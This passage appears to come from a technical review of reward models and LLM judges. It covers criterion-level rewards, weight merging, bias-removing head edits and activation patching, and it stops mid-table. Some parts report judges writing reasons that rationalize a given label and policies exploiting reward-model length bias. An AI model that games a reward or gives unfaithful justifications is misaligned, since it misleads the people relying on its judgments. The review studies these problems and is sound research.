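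Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%. Some of the gain may come from the instruction to solve the problem first, because the untrained model was given an ordinary prompt without it. Sun and colleagues describe the method as independent of stronger models. This is true of the reasoning traces, but part of the reward came from Skywork's reward model, which was trained on millions of preferences.

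### Rewarding each criterion

Most of what a judge writes isn't as easy to check as a solution to a math problem. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called STEP-GRM to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The method makes the judge's reasoning easier to check by giving it a fixed structure. The judge writes a list of criteria for the prompt, such as "The response should list exact quantities for every ingredient". After each criterion, it states whether answer A or answer B is better on that point, or whether they are equal. Then it gives an overall verdict.

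The training data comes from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which writes judgments in this format. Training has three stages. The researchers first train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, the probe, on 10,000 examples of single criteria taken from the larger model's judgments. The probe sees the prompt, both answers and one criterion, but not the judge's other criteria or its overall verdict. Its weights stay fixed from then on. The judge then learns from 20,000 of the larger model's full judgments by supervised fine-tuning. In the last stage, GRPO trains the judge with the reward

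R = R_verdict + R_criteria + 0.2 R_format

where R_verdict is 1 for a correct overall verdict and R_criteria is the share of criteria on which the judge and the probe agree. With a perfect format, a correct verdict earns 1.6 if the probe agrees on two of five criteria and 2.2 if it agrees on all five. A judge that declares its favorite the winner on every criterion therefore loses reward wherever the probe disagrees. The reward also distinguishes between judgments when all eight verdicts in a group are correct, where a verdict reward alone would teach nothing.

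The researchers picked pairs that the fine-tuned judge got right in two to six of eight attempts, which keeps the verdict advantages away from the extremes. They also had the same model process its own judgment a second time with a good list of reference criteria in the prompt, and training reinforced the tokens that the list made more probable. At test time, the judge works without the reference criteria or the probe.

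In the table below, the two benchmark columns are for Qwen3-4B. The other columns are from HelpSteer3, where a language model turned people's written reasons into reference criteria. "Criteria found" measures how well the judge's criteria match the reference criteria, and "criteria judged correctly" is its accuracy on the criteria that match.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdicts | Criteria found | Criteria judged correctly |
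|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 83.1 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| GRPO, verdict reward only | 83.5 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Full method without criterion reward | 83.7 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| Full method without reference criteria | 83.9 | 73.9 | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| Full method | 85.3 | 74.0 | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Training on the verdict alone raised verdict accuracy by 2.2 points while accuracy on the criteria fell by 4.3. The training curves also show that without the criterion reward, the judge's verdicts kept improving as its agreement with the probe dropped sharply.

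The benefits for benchmark accuracy are less certain. Removing the criterion reward lowers accuracy by 1.6 points on RewardBench and 0.5 on RM-Bench, and the standard error of a RewardBench average at this level is about 0.7 points. The 9.3-point difference in criteria judged correctly is much larger, but one Qwen3.5 model did the scoring and another supplied the training judgments, so the two may tend to judge alike.

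The criterion reward helps little unless the probe is trained. With an untrained Qwen3-4B as the probe, the judge averaged 78.5 on the two benchmarks, no better than the 78.6 it averaged without any criterion reward. An untrained 32-billion-parameter probe raised the average to 78.9, and the trained 4-billion-parameter probe raised it to 79.7. The criterion reward therefore mostly adds the larger model's assessments of individual criteria, in a form the judge can learn from while writing its own judgments.

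Chen, Zhao and colleagues report no score for the untrained Qwen3-4B, but Jayarao and colleagues tested that model on the same benchmark with a different prompt.

| Qwen3-4B judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Untrained, thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |
| STEP-GRM, thinking off | 91.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 80.0 | 85.3 |

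STEP-GRM scores about 6 points higher than the untrained model with thinking off, with nearly all of the gain in Chat Hard, but more than 4 points lower than the same model with thinking on. A developer who only wanted a high RewardBench score would therefore do better to use the untrained model with thinking on. STEP-GRM's low Reasoning score is probably due to its format, because a list of criteria with a letter after each leaves no room to solve a problem or trace a program. Training with thinking on might combine both advantages, but the researchers turned it off to keep the format consistent.

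### Do the reasons explain the verdict?

A judge's written reason may have no influence on its verdict, and even one that does may be a bad reason. There is fairly strong evidence that written reasons do influence verdicts. Switching on thinking raised accuracy by 10 points, which wouldn't happen if the model had always decided before it started writing. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that forbidding explanations made weaker judges much less consistent on difficult comparisons, though a few of the strongest held steady or improved.

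*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes a more direct test on 398 pairs, using a judge that reasons in compressed internal states instead of words. The researchers changed one grading criterion, let the judge reason, and then inserted that reasoning into a run whose prompt still had the original criteria. The judge's preference shifted toward the answer that was better under the changed criterion. Nothing else in the run had changed, so the reasoning had carried the information. It is still an open question whether the same holds for reasoning in ordinary words.

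A judge's written reasoning may settle the verdict before the judge states it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), researchers tried to use the probabilities of the verdict words to find out whether a judge had considered another option. They concluded that the written reasoning had already determined the verdict and that the verdict words only repeated it. Verdict-token probabilities are therefore a poor source of graded scores for a judge that reasons first.

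A judge may still pick a favorite early, on superficial grounds, and then write reasons to match. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this after GRPO with a reward for the verdict only. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge also recovered fewer of the reasons people had given, 21% instead of 25%. Lai and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict came with reasons that missed the decisive point. Training on verdicts alone raised that rate in five of six comparisons, for example from 40.0% to 46.9% for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3.

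These measures compare a judge's reasons with reference reasons, so they test whether the reasons are good, not whether they caused the verdict. In one example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user asked for advertisements within a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini preferred the right answer, but gave as its reasons that the heading mentioned the limit and the text used emoji, and did not check the length. Those are poor reasons, but they could still be why the model chose that answer.

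Experiments that change the input are a better test of whether a judge's stated reasoning determines its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that when researchers changed the labels attached to summaries, judges often wrote explanations that rationalized the label. The study covers only summarization and gives no confidence intervals. In the neighboring field of law, *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested seven models that had to name the statute or precedent behind a verdict. They named the right one in at least two thirds of cases. But when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated one, the verdict changed in at most 22% of cases on one benchmark and 30% to 77% on the others.

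Together, the experiments suggest that a judge's verdict usually depends on the text before it, but that the reasons in this text don't reliably show what decided it. A similar test on STEP-GRM would reverse the judge's decision on one criterion, let it continue, and record how often the overall verdict changed. If the verdict rarely changed, the criteria would have little influence on it, however well they matched the probe's.

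Rewarding a judge for good reasons improves its reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching human reasons, which raised the share of human reasons recovered to 37% and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. With this combined reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% with the verdict reward alone. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Human reasons are expensive to collect, so *Judging the Justification* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need reference explanations. The method ranks correct verdicts above wrong ones and, among judgments with the same correct verdict, ranks higher those whose reasons better support the verdict.

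## Patching the weights: merging in a specialist and editing the scoring head

Retraining a reward model every time someone finds a weakness is expensive. Developers can patch it without further training, either by averaging its weights with those of another model or by changing the few thousand numbers in its scoring head. Both patches shift the scores of all answers, including those the model already ranked correctly, so improving it on one kind of question can make it worse on another.

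### Averaging the weights of two models

The method comes from image classification. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested it on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. CLIP did well on many tasks but poorly on others, such as reading handwritten digits. Fine-tuning on a weak task can make a model worse at tasks it did well before, so the researchers averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning in varying proportions. They picked the proportion with the best average accuracy on held-out examples from the weak task and from a task CLIP already did well. Accuracy on nine weak tasks rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, fell by less than one point. Larger models were easier to patch, apparently because fine-tuning changes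 their weights less.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, used the same kind of averaging to add expertise to a reward model. They trained a reward model from Llama 2 7B on general preferences, then merged it with a specialist in math or code that also descended from Llama 2 7B. The formula for the inner layers is

θ_merged = λ θ_specialist + (1 − λ) θ_reward

They averaged the embeddings (the input vectors for each token) in the same way, except for tokens that only one model had. The scoring head came unchanged from the reward model, because the specialist had none.

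The common ancestor matters because it lets the formula add up changes. If θ₀ stands for the ancestor's weights and Δ for what each model's training added to them, then

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ Δ_specialist + (1 − λ) Δ_reward

With λ = 0.35, the merged model keeps 65% of the change from reward training and takes on 35% of the change from math training. The old head can still score the new hidden states if both changes are small enough to leave most of the hidden states' structure intact. The changes can also nearly cancel. If reward training raised a weight by 0.10 and math training lowered it by 0.20, the merged weight is only 0.005 below the ancestor's (0.65 × 0.10 − 0.35 × 0.20 = −0.005).

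The researchers chose λ using small labeled sets of math and code pairs from Auto-J Eval, in which GPT-4 had marked the better answer. They also tested values from 0 to 1 on RewardBench in steps of 0.05, found that large values hurt performance, and recommend 0.2 to 0.5. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 32 math pairs and 84 code pairs. If so, the math gain on Auto-J, from 84.4% to 87.5%, comes from a single pair, which is far too little to distinguish one λ from nearby values.

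### What the merged model gained and lost

The table gives RewardBench scores for λ = 0.35. The average counts the four official categories equally, and code and math each make up half of the Reasoning score.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Code | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 | 65.4 |
| Merged with MetaMath (math) | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 | 66.6 |
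| Merged with MAmmoTH (math) | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 67.3 |
| Merged with a code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 | 65.9 |

Merging in MAmmoTH raised the Math score by 17 points but the average by only 1.9, partly because the Chat Hard and Safety scores fell. In both of those categories, the original reward model already scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

Lin, Li and colleagues conclude that a math specialist helps most with math and a code specialist most with code, but their RewardBench scores support only the claim about math. MetaMath, the math specialist, raised the Code score by 6.8 points, while the code specialist raised it by 5.4. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general changes, such as better reasoning or a weaker preference for some surface feature. Merging the reward model with an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 2 would show how much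 of the gain requires a specialist.

A second test supports the same conclusion. The researchers merged a Mistral reward model with a newer math specialist, which raised its RewardBench Math score from 55.0 to 85.0. But when the merged model picked the best of 16 answers to grade-school math problems, accuracy rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%. Since style can reveal which answer is correct in RewardBench's math pairs, part of the 30-point gain could come from a change in which style the model favors. Merging the Llama reward model with MetaMath produced a larger best-of-16 gain, from 35.3% to 40.7%.

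The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning the reward model on the small set used to choose λ would work better. Fine-tuning on the Auto-J math pairs raised the RewardBench Math score only from 68.2 to 68.7. But training on 32 pairs in batches of eight meant only about four updates, so this was a weak test of fine-tuning.

The safety score also fell in the Mistral merge. Lin, Li and colleagues suspect that learning to judge safety conflicts with learning to judge reasoning. A simpler possibility is that merging diluted the reward training, since the merged model keeps only 65% of the weight changes from that training. Merging the reward model with its own starting model at the same λ would test this.

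### Merging work since DogeRM

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, ran that kind of merge on reward models for generated images, hoping to recover abilities that the conversion had damaged. They measured the damage by comparing HPSv3, a reward model, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. Qwen's score for an image was its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the image was a good image of its prompt. The conversion raised accuracy on human preferences from 56.6% to 66.8% but lowered accuracy on tests of counting, position and composition from 89.4% to 76.5%.

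They then trained a smaller reward model and averaged it with its starting model in varying proportions. No mixture predicted preferences better than the unmerged reward model. Visual understanding scores fell below a straight line between the two endpoints' scores, and were especially low when the mixture was mostly starting model. One possible reason is that the scoring head was trained on the fine-tuned network's hidden states and worked poorly with the original network's. The same mismatch could explain why large values of λ hurt performance in *DogeRM*.

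Training with low-rank adapters didn't preserve much visual understanding either. Adding training pairs with the same image and two different prompts worked. For each pair, the model has to pick the prompt that matches the image.

*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) merges a text reward model with a vision-language model, using plain averaging and several more elaborate methods, and tunes the merging settings on 400 validation examples. *UMM-RM* (2025) instead merges parts of a single reward model. During training, some of the model's layers contain several parallel subnetworks, called experts. After training, a weighted average of the experts turns each of these layers back into an ordinary one, which is meant to reduce the influence of any expert whose errors a policy could exploit.

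### Removing a direction from the head

Removing an unwanted direction u from the scoring head's weights w is a narrower patch, because the network beneath the head stays the same. Fein and colleagues estimate u by averaging the hidden states of answers with the feature and subtracting the average for answers without it. They remove u from the hidden state h, which for a linear head gives the same scores as editing the head:

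w · (h − (u · h)u) = (w − (w · u)u) · h

Their study is useful because it checks general accuracy. Removing the length direction lowered the average RewardBench 2 score of five reward models from 70.1 to 69.3, and removing a direction for expressions of uncertainty left it at 70.1. The researchers accept losses of less than 5 points, a generous margin, but the measured losses were much smaller. Removing the length direction also had only a small benefit in use, raising accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models chose among 64 answers to math problems.

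The same edit can help one model and damage another. Fully removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between preferring "high confidence" and being able to answer the question from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama model. In the Llama model, these directions apparently carried information about correctness. The method failed on sycophancy, because making the models less willing to agree with users' wrong answers also made them less willing to agree with right ones, or had other drawbacks.

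Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, removed several directions at once. They built pairs of answers in which the worse one has a specific flaw, such as an invented legal citation, but is close to the better one in length and structure. For each of eight reward models, they picked the three or four flaws it handled worst and estimated directions only from pairs it had misjudged, typically about nine per flaw. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by 21.1 points on average. On the other categories it rose by about 1 point, although three of the eight models got worse.

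The chosen edit strength was above 1 for every model. At a strength of 1, the unwanted features no longer affect the score, and above 1 they lower it. For one Mistral model the strength was 2.5, so the penalty was larger than the original bonus. The effects varied by subject. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 32.6 points on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs and lost 7.4 on the hard math pairs. The researchers used RM-Bench results to help choose the strength, so the benchmark isn't an independent check.

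### How BiasReducer edits the head

To use a fixed edit, the developer must know which bias matters. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead prepares edits for seven attributes in advance and uses a program to choose among them for each new dataset. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

The first stage finds where the reward model represents each attribute. The researchers took about 54,000 preference pairs from Skywork and computed the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers. They trained a small network to describe each difference with a limited number of active coordinates, from which a decoder reconstructs the difference. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for breaking hidden states into interpretable parts, except that it reserves one coordinate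 for each attribute.

Two kinds of supervision tie these coordinates to attributes. The length coordinate, for example, has to track differences in word count between natural answers, and it has to rise when a rewrite lengthens an answer and fall when a rewrite shortens it. Another coordinate absorbs changes common to all rewrites, to keep traces of the rewriting process out of the attribute coordinates. On held-out pairs, the average correlation between the coordinates and the measured attributes was 0.55, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

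The second stage turns each coordinate into an edit. For attribute a, let zₐ be the value of its coordinate and Cₐ the covariance between the hidden state and zₐ over many answers. Cₐ is a vector that points in the direction in which hidden states tend to move as the attribute increases. The edited head is

wₐ(λ) = w − λ [(w · Cₐ) / (Cₐ · Cₐ)] Cₐ

The covariance between the reward and the attribute is w · Cₐ before the edit and (1 − λ)(w · Cₐ) after it. A strength λ of 0.5 halves the covariance, 1 removes it, and 1.5 leaves it at half its original size with the opposite sign. This calculation covers only the linear part of the relationship, as measured by the learned coordinate.

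Suppose the head w is (2, 1) and the length direction C is (1, 0). Then w · C = 2 and C · C = 1. A strength of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 × 2 × (1, 0) = (1, 0) from the head, which leaves (1, 1). The next table shows the scores of four invented answers at several strengths. In the first pair, the short answer is correct and the long one is wrong. In the second pair, the long answer is better because the short one leaves something out.

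| Strength | Head | Short, correct (1, 3) | Long, wrong (3, 0) | Long, complete (3, 2) | Short, incomplete (1, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | (−1, 1) | 2 | −3 | −1 | 1.5 |

Without the edit, the model gets the first pair wrong, and with the edit at full strength, it gets the second pair wrong. It ranks both correctly only at a strength of 0.5. Length is often a sign of completeness, so removing all its influence can discard useful evidence.

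Liu, Miao and colleagues limit this damage by capping how much accuracy can fall. For each attribute, they try 12 strengths from 0.125 to 2 and keep the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy by more than 2 points on about 13,000 held-out Skywork pairs. If every strength lowers accuracy by more than 2 points, the program drops the attribute.

The third stage selects edits for a new dataset without any preference labels. The program ranks the attributes by how strongly the original rewards vary with them on the new answers, ranks them again by how much each edit changes the scores, and adds the two ranks. One version applies only the top edit. The other applies up to four in turn and checks the combined head against the 2-point budget. In 86% of test cases, the selected set included the most helpful single edit, compared with the 57% expected from choosing four of the seven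 at random. With 200 unlabeled answer pairs, the top choice matched the choice from the full dataset 97% of the time.

### Results on five reward models

The researchers edited five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and compared editing with two kinds of fine-tuning. The first follows RRM, an earlier method that builds extra training pairs from existing preference data. The second trains on pairs made from rewrites that change the seven attributes. Both mix the new pairs with ordinary preference pairs.

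| Benchmark | Original | RRM fine-tuning | Rewrite fine-tuning | One edit | Up to four edits | Gain from up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.8 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 73.9 | 6.9 |

The 18.0-point gain is on Arena-StyleConflict, and the 6.9-point gain is on JudgeBiasBench. The paper's introduction names JudgeBiasBench second but lists the gains as 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9, so a reader could easily swap the last two.

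RM-Mistral-7B gained 35.8 points on Arena-StyleConflict, and the other four models gained 13.5 on average. RRM fine-tuning beat the edits on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

The edits also had an advantage over fine-tuning because the program chose them using each benchmark's answers, though not the labels. A fairer comparison applies the single edit that did best on the Skywork pairs to every benchmark. That edit gained 6.6 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs and 10.1 on Arena-StyleConflict, still more than RRM's 4.2 and 4.8, but only 1.0 on JudgeBiasBench, compared with RRM's 4.6. Selecting edits for each dataset therefore accounts for most of the method's success on JudgeBiasBench, which has seven subsets with different biases.

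### When the benchmark targets the bias

Arena-StyleConflict consists of 1,000 pairs of answers in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%, while choosing at random would score about 50%. The edited reward models also score about 50%, 17 points more than the original ones. This gain shows that editing weakened a strong preference for long, formatted answers, but not that the models became better at recognizing good ones.

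RM-Bench's hard pairs have the same weakness, since the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. Even after editing, the average was 44.8% on hard chat pairs and 43.7% on hard code pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. JudgeBiasBench gives somewhat better evidence because the original models already scored 67.0%, so adding noise would lower their scores. But a model could still raise its score on this benchmark by penalizing the attribute regardless of the answer's quality.

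The evaluation lacks a test on pairs where style and quality agree. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that an unedited RM-Mistral-7B scores 88.6 on the easy pairs, 67.1 on the normal and 34.9 on the hard in the full RM-Bench. The style preference that causes failures on hard pairs also produces many of the successes on easy ones, where the right answer is more elaborate. An edit that removes this preference should therefore lower accuracy on the easy pairs, as the intervention in *Patterning in Practice* did.

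BiasReducer's only check on general accuracy is the 2-point budget. The procedure looks for the largest change in scores within that budget, so it will often use up much of it. The budget can also limit debiasing. For GRM-8B, a Llama-based reward model, a strength of 1 would have raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 22.8 points, but it must have exceeded the budget, because the procedure chose a weaker edit that gained 9.2 points.

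Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common style conflicts are. If an edit gains 18 points on conflicts and loses 2 on all other pairs, overall accuracy improves only when conflicts make up more than 10% of comparisons. A loss on the Skywork pairs is also hard to interpret. If their labels partly reflect a preference for long answers, a less biased reward model would disagree with them more often without being worse. Running the edited heads on RewardBench 2 and on the easy and normal pairs of RM-Bench would give a clearer answer and require no further training.

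### Best-of-N and policy training with an edited head

Liu, Miao and colleagues also used the edited RM-Mistral-7B to select outputs from two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and to train those policies. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions not to reward length or formatting, and separately marked unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

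In best-of-N sampling with 16, 64 and 256 candidates, the head with up to four edits chose answers that were 10% to 17% shorter. Quality rose by 0.01 to 0.23 points, and each policy's largest gain came at 16 candidates. The next table shows the results of training the policies with GRPO.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
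| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

With the original reward model, Qwen's answers grew by 57 words and hardly improved. The edited head prevented most of that growth, and quality was no worse for either policy. This is better evidence than the benchmark gains, because a head that had just become noisier would be unlikely to lead to shorter answers of equal quality.

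The evaluation used 100 prompts, so the drop in sycophancy for Llama is only eight answers. Verbosity fell by 15 or 16 answers for each policy, which is more convincing. If the quality ratings of individual answers have a standard deviation of about 2, each average has a standard error of 0.2, and Qwen's gain of 0.24 could easily be chance. The tests also cover only the reward model with the largest gains on Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench. Editing raised the Arena-StyleConflict score of GRM-3B, a smaller Llama-based model, by just 7.4 points, and a policy trained with that model might change much less.

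## Patching activations to find where a preference is computed

Researchers use activation patching to investigate how the network beneath a scoring head distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and which layers changed in the conversion to a reward model. Editing the head changes the scores but isn't enough to determine either. In activation patching, researchers swap activations during a single run to measure their effect, not to build a judge.

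### The procedure on one preference pair

Each layer has two parts that researchers can swap separately: attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's state on its own. A patching experiment on a reward model works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the model on the good answer and on the bad answer, and stores the output of every attention and MLP component.
2. The model runs on the good answer again, but one component's output is now the stored output from the bad answer. All later components compute their outputs from the altered state.
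3. The researcher records how far the score falls and divides this by the original gap between the answers.
4. The researcher repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other component. A model with 32 layers has 64.

Suppose the good answer scores 3.0 and the bad one 1.0. If the swap lowers the good answer's score to 2.2, it has removed 0.8 of the 2.0 gap, or 40%.

This version tests whether the component's normal output is necessary for the high score. Inserting the good answer's activation into the run on the bad answer instead tests whether it is sufficient to raise the score. A third version replaces the output with zeros, which measures the effect of removing the component altogether. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the tests of necessity and sufficiency can give opposite results. Suppose two components, A and B, each detect that an answer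 is correct:

| How the model uses A and B | Bad answer's A in the good run (necessity) | Good answer's A in the bad run (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| High score requires both | Score falls | No change |
| High score requires either one | No change | Score rises |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that A plays no part in the judgment.

### Splitting the score into contributions

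Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapted such tools to models with a scoring head and applied them to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. The starting point is that every component adds its output to a running hidden state. The score is a linear function of the final state, so it splits into a sum:

r = w · e + Σ (w · a_ℓ + w · m_ℓ) + b

Here e is the last token's input vector, a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the outputs of layer ℓ's attention and MLP at that token, and w and b are the scoring head's parameters. If the last MLP adds 4.0 to the good answer's score and 1.5 to the bad answer's, it contributes 2.5 to the gap. This split is approximate because, before applying the head, the network rescales the final state by a factor that differs between answers.

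Adding up the terms layer by layer shows how the gap develops. Nadaf defines the depth of a preference as the first layer at which the gap reaches half its final value. In Skywork's model, the average depth was between 0.90 and 0.93 of the way through the network for all four kinds of pairs (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity). In ArmoRM, the average was between 0.64 and 0.78, and the depth varied far more from pair to pair.

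Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's design, which combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt. The method may also be partly responsible, because it replaces the 19 objectives with their average direction, which isn't the direction ArmoRM uses for any given prompt. The resulting gaps are only 0.02 to 0.10 on average, and when the final gap is close to zero, an early layer can easily reach half of it by chance.

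A depth of 0.90 also doesn't mean the model decides that late. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied judges that give written verdicts. Swapping the hidden state could flip the verdict starting at a median depth of 0.58, but the model's own output layer could not read the verdict from the hidden state until about 0.91. The middle layers apparently hold the decision in a form that later layers can use but the output layer can't. They tested only ten depths, so 0.58 is approximate.

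### Contribution versus causal effect

The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors to the gap in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every model and kind of pair that Nadaf ranked. If large contributions meant large causal effects, swapping that MLP should change the score a great deal. Nadaf ranked all 64 components by contribution and by the effect of swapping them, using the test of necessity, and computed the correlation between the ranks:

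| Kind of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points to the gap, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points.

Each correlation comes from a single pair, so the means cover three pairs per model rather than 695. The sample is probably this small because patching is slow. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with about 10 seconds for splitting a score, so patching every pair would have taken two weeks per model.

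Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, meaning that other components make up for the swapped one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment on language models in which backup components restored about 70% of a lost effect. At that rate, a component contributing 2.0 points would have a measured effect of only 0.6. Nonlinearity can produce the opposite error, because an early component may add almost nothing to the score directly, yet later layers may depend on its output for everything they compute.

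Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no later component could compensate for the swap. Swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly its contribution of 5.60. A more likely cause is that the software copies activations position by position, only up to the length of the shorter text. If the bad answer is shorter, the good answer's last token keeps its original activation, and swapping the last MLP has no effect because the head uses only that token.

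Copying by position could also inflate the effects of early layers. The two answers usually have different words at the same position, so the swap combines one word's input vector with the first MLP's output for another word. The resulting change of 30.31 points is nearly five times the average gap for helpfulness pairs (6.4), which suggests the swap disrupted the computation instead of making the good answer look like the bad one. Together, these two problems could produce a negative correlation even in a model where contributions predicted effects well.

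Larger tests still support a weaker version of the conclusion. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared each component's contribution with the effect of disabling it, and found an average rank correlation of 0.31 across 41 judges and 0.32 for scalar reward models. In the judges, 82% of the effect they traced passed indirectly through later components, and the sum of contributions omits this part. A component's contribution is therefore a poor predictor of its causal effect, though the two are probably not inversely related.

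Interventions are more useful for finding the sources of a bias. When Mukherjee and Sitaram disabled the attention heads most responsible for position bias, the bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they disabled random heads. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds that, in two scalar reward models, the neurons whose activity tracks biases such as length are mostly in the early layers.

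### Swapping layers between a model and its tuned version

The *reward-lens* experiments don't include the starting models, so they can't show what the conversion changed. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compares a model before and after tuning, although the tuned model writes text and has no scoring head. The models are the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version, which have 16 layers each. Chaudhury used 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and measured the margin

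log p(better answer) − log p(worse answer)

Both models process the same text, so their words match, and the tuned model's hidden states replace the pretrained model's at one layer. Swaps in the middle layers raised the margin, while early and late swaps had little effect on it. Random activations and swaps from the pretrained model into the tuned one both had almost no effect.

A regression that drops weak predictors kept only layer 8 when predicting a swap's effect from the distance between the two models' states. At layer 9, a simplified swap with four directions gave a mean of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full swap. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is confined to a few directions in the middle layers.

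The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Replacing the whole hidden state after layer 8 is equivalent to running a hybrid model, with the tuned model's layers up to that point and the pretrained model's layers above it. The reverse swap puts the pretrained model's layers below and the tuned model's layers above. If the reverse swap barely changes the margin, the tuned upper layers can produce the preference from the pretrained model's states, so the tuning must have changed the upper layers too.

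The small effect of late swaps is also puzzling. A swap after the last layer combines all the tuned model's layers with the pretrained model's output layer, so the margin should be close to the tuned model's. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) omits the final layer from a similar experiment for this reason. If late swaps change little, the tuned model may hardly differ from the pretrained one on these pairs, and the large effects in the middle would need another explanation. Comparing every swap with both models' unpatched margins would settle this.

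The regression coefficient for layer 8 was −0.18, so larger differences between the models went with slightly smaller effects. The coefficient is also tiny next to a mean of 160, if both figures are in the same units. Chaudhury gives the four directions' share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. If the second figure is right, the simplified swap is almost identical to the full one, so the matching results are unsurprising.

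*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that swapping activations between models shows where information takes effect during a run. Even a clean result would not identify the weights that tuning changed, because the tuned state at layer 8 can reflect changes to any of the layers below it.

### A judge compared with its starting model

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, provide the most direct test of a conversion. They compared Themis, a judge that rates texts from 1 to 5, with the pretrained Llama-3-8B it came from. They inserted one small error, such as a wrong name or tense, into each of a set of news summaries and recorded which tokens had changed. They then inserted activations from the correct summary into the run on the faulty one, to test whether those activations are sufficient to restore the original behavior. An effect of 1 means that they restore it fully.

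| Measurement | Llama-3-8B | Themis |
|---|---|---|
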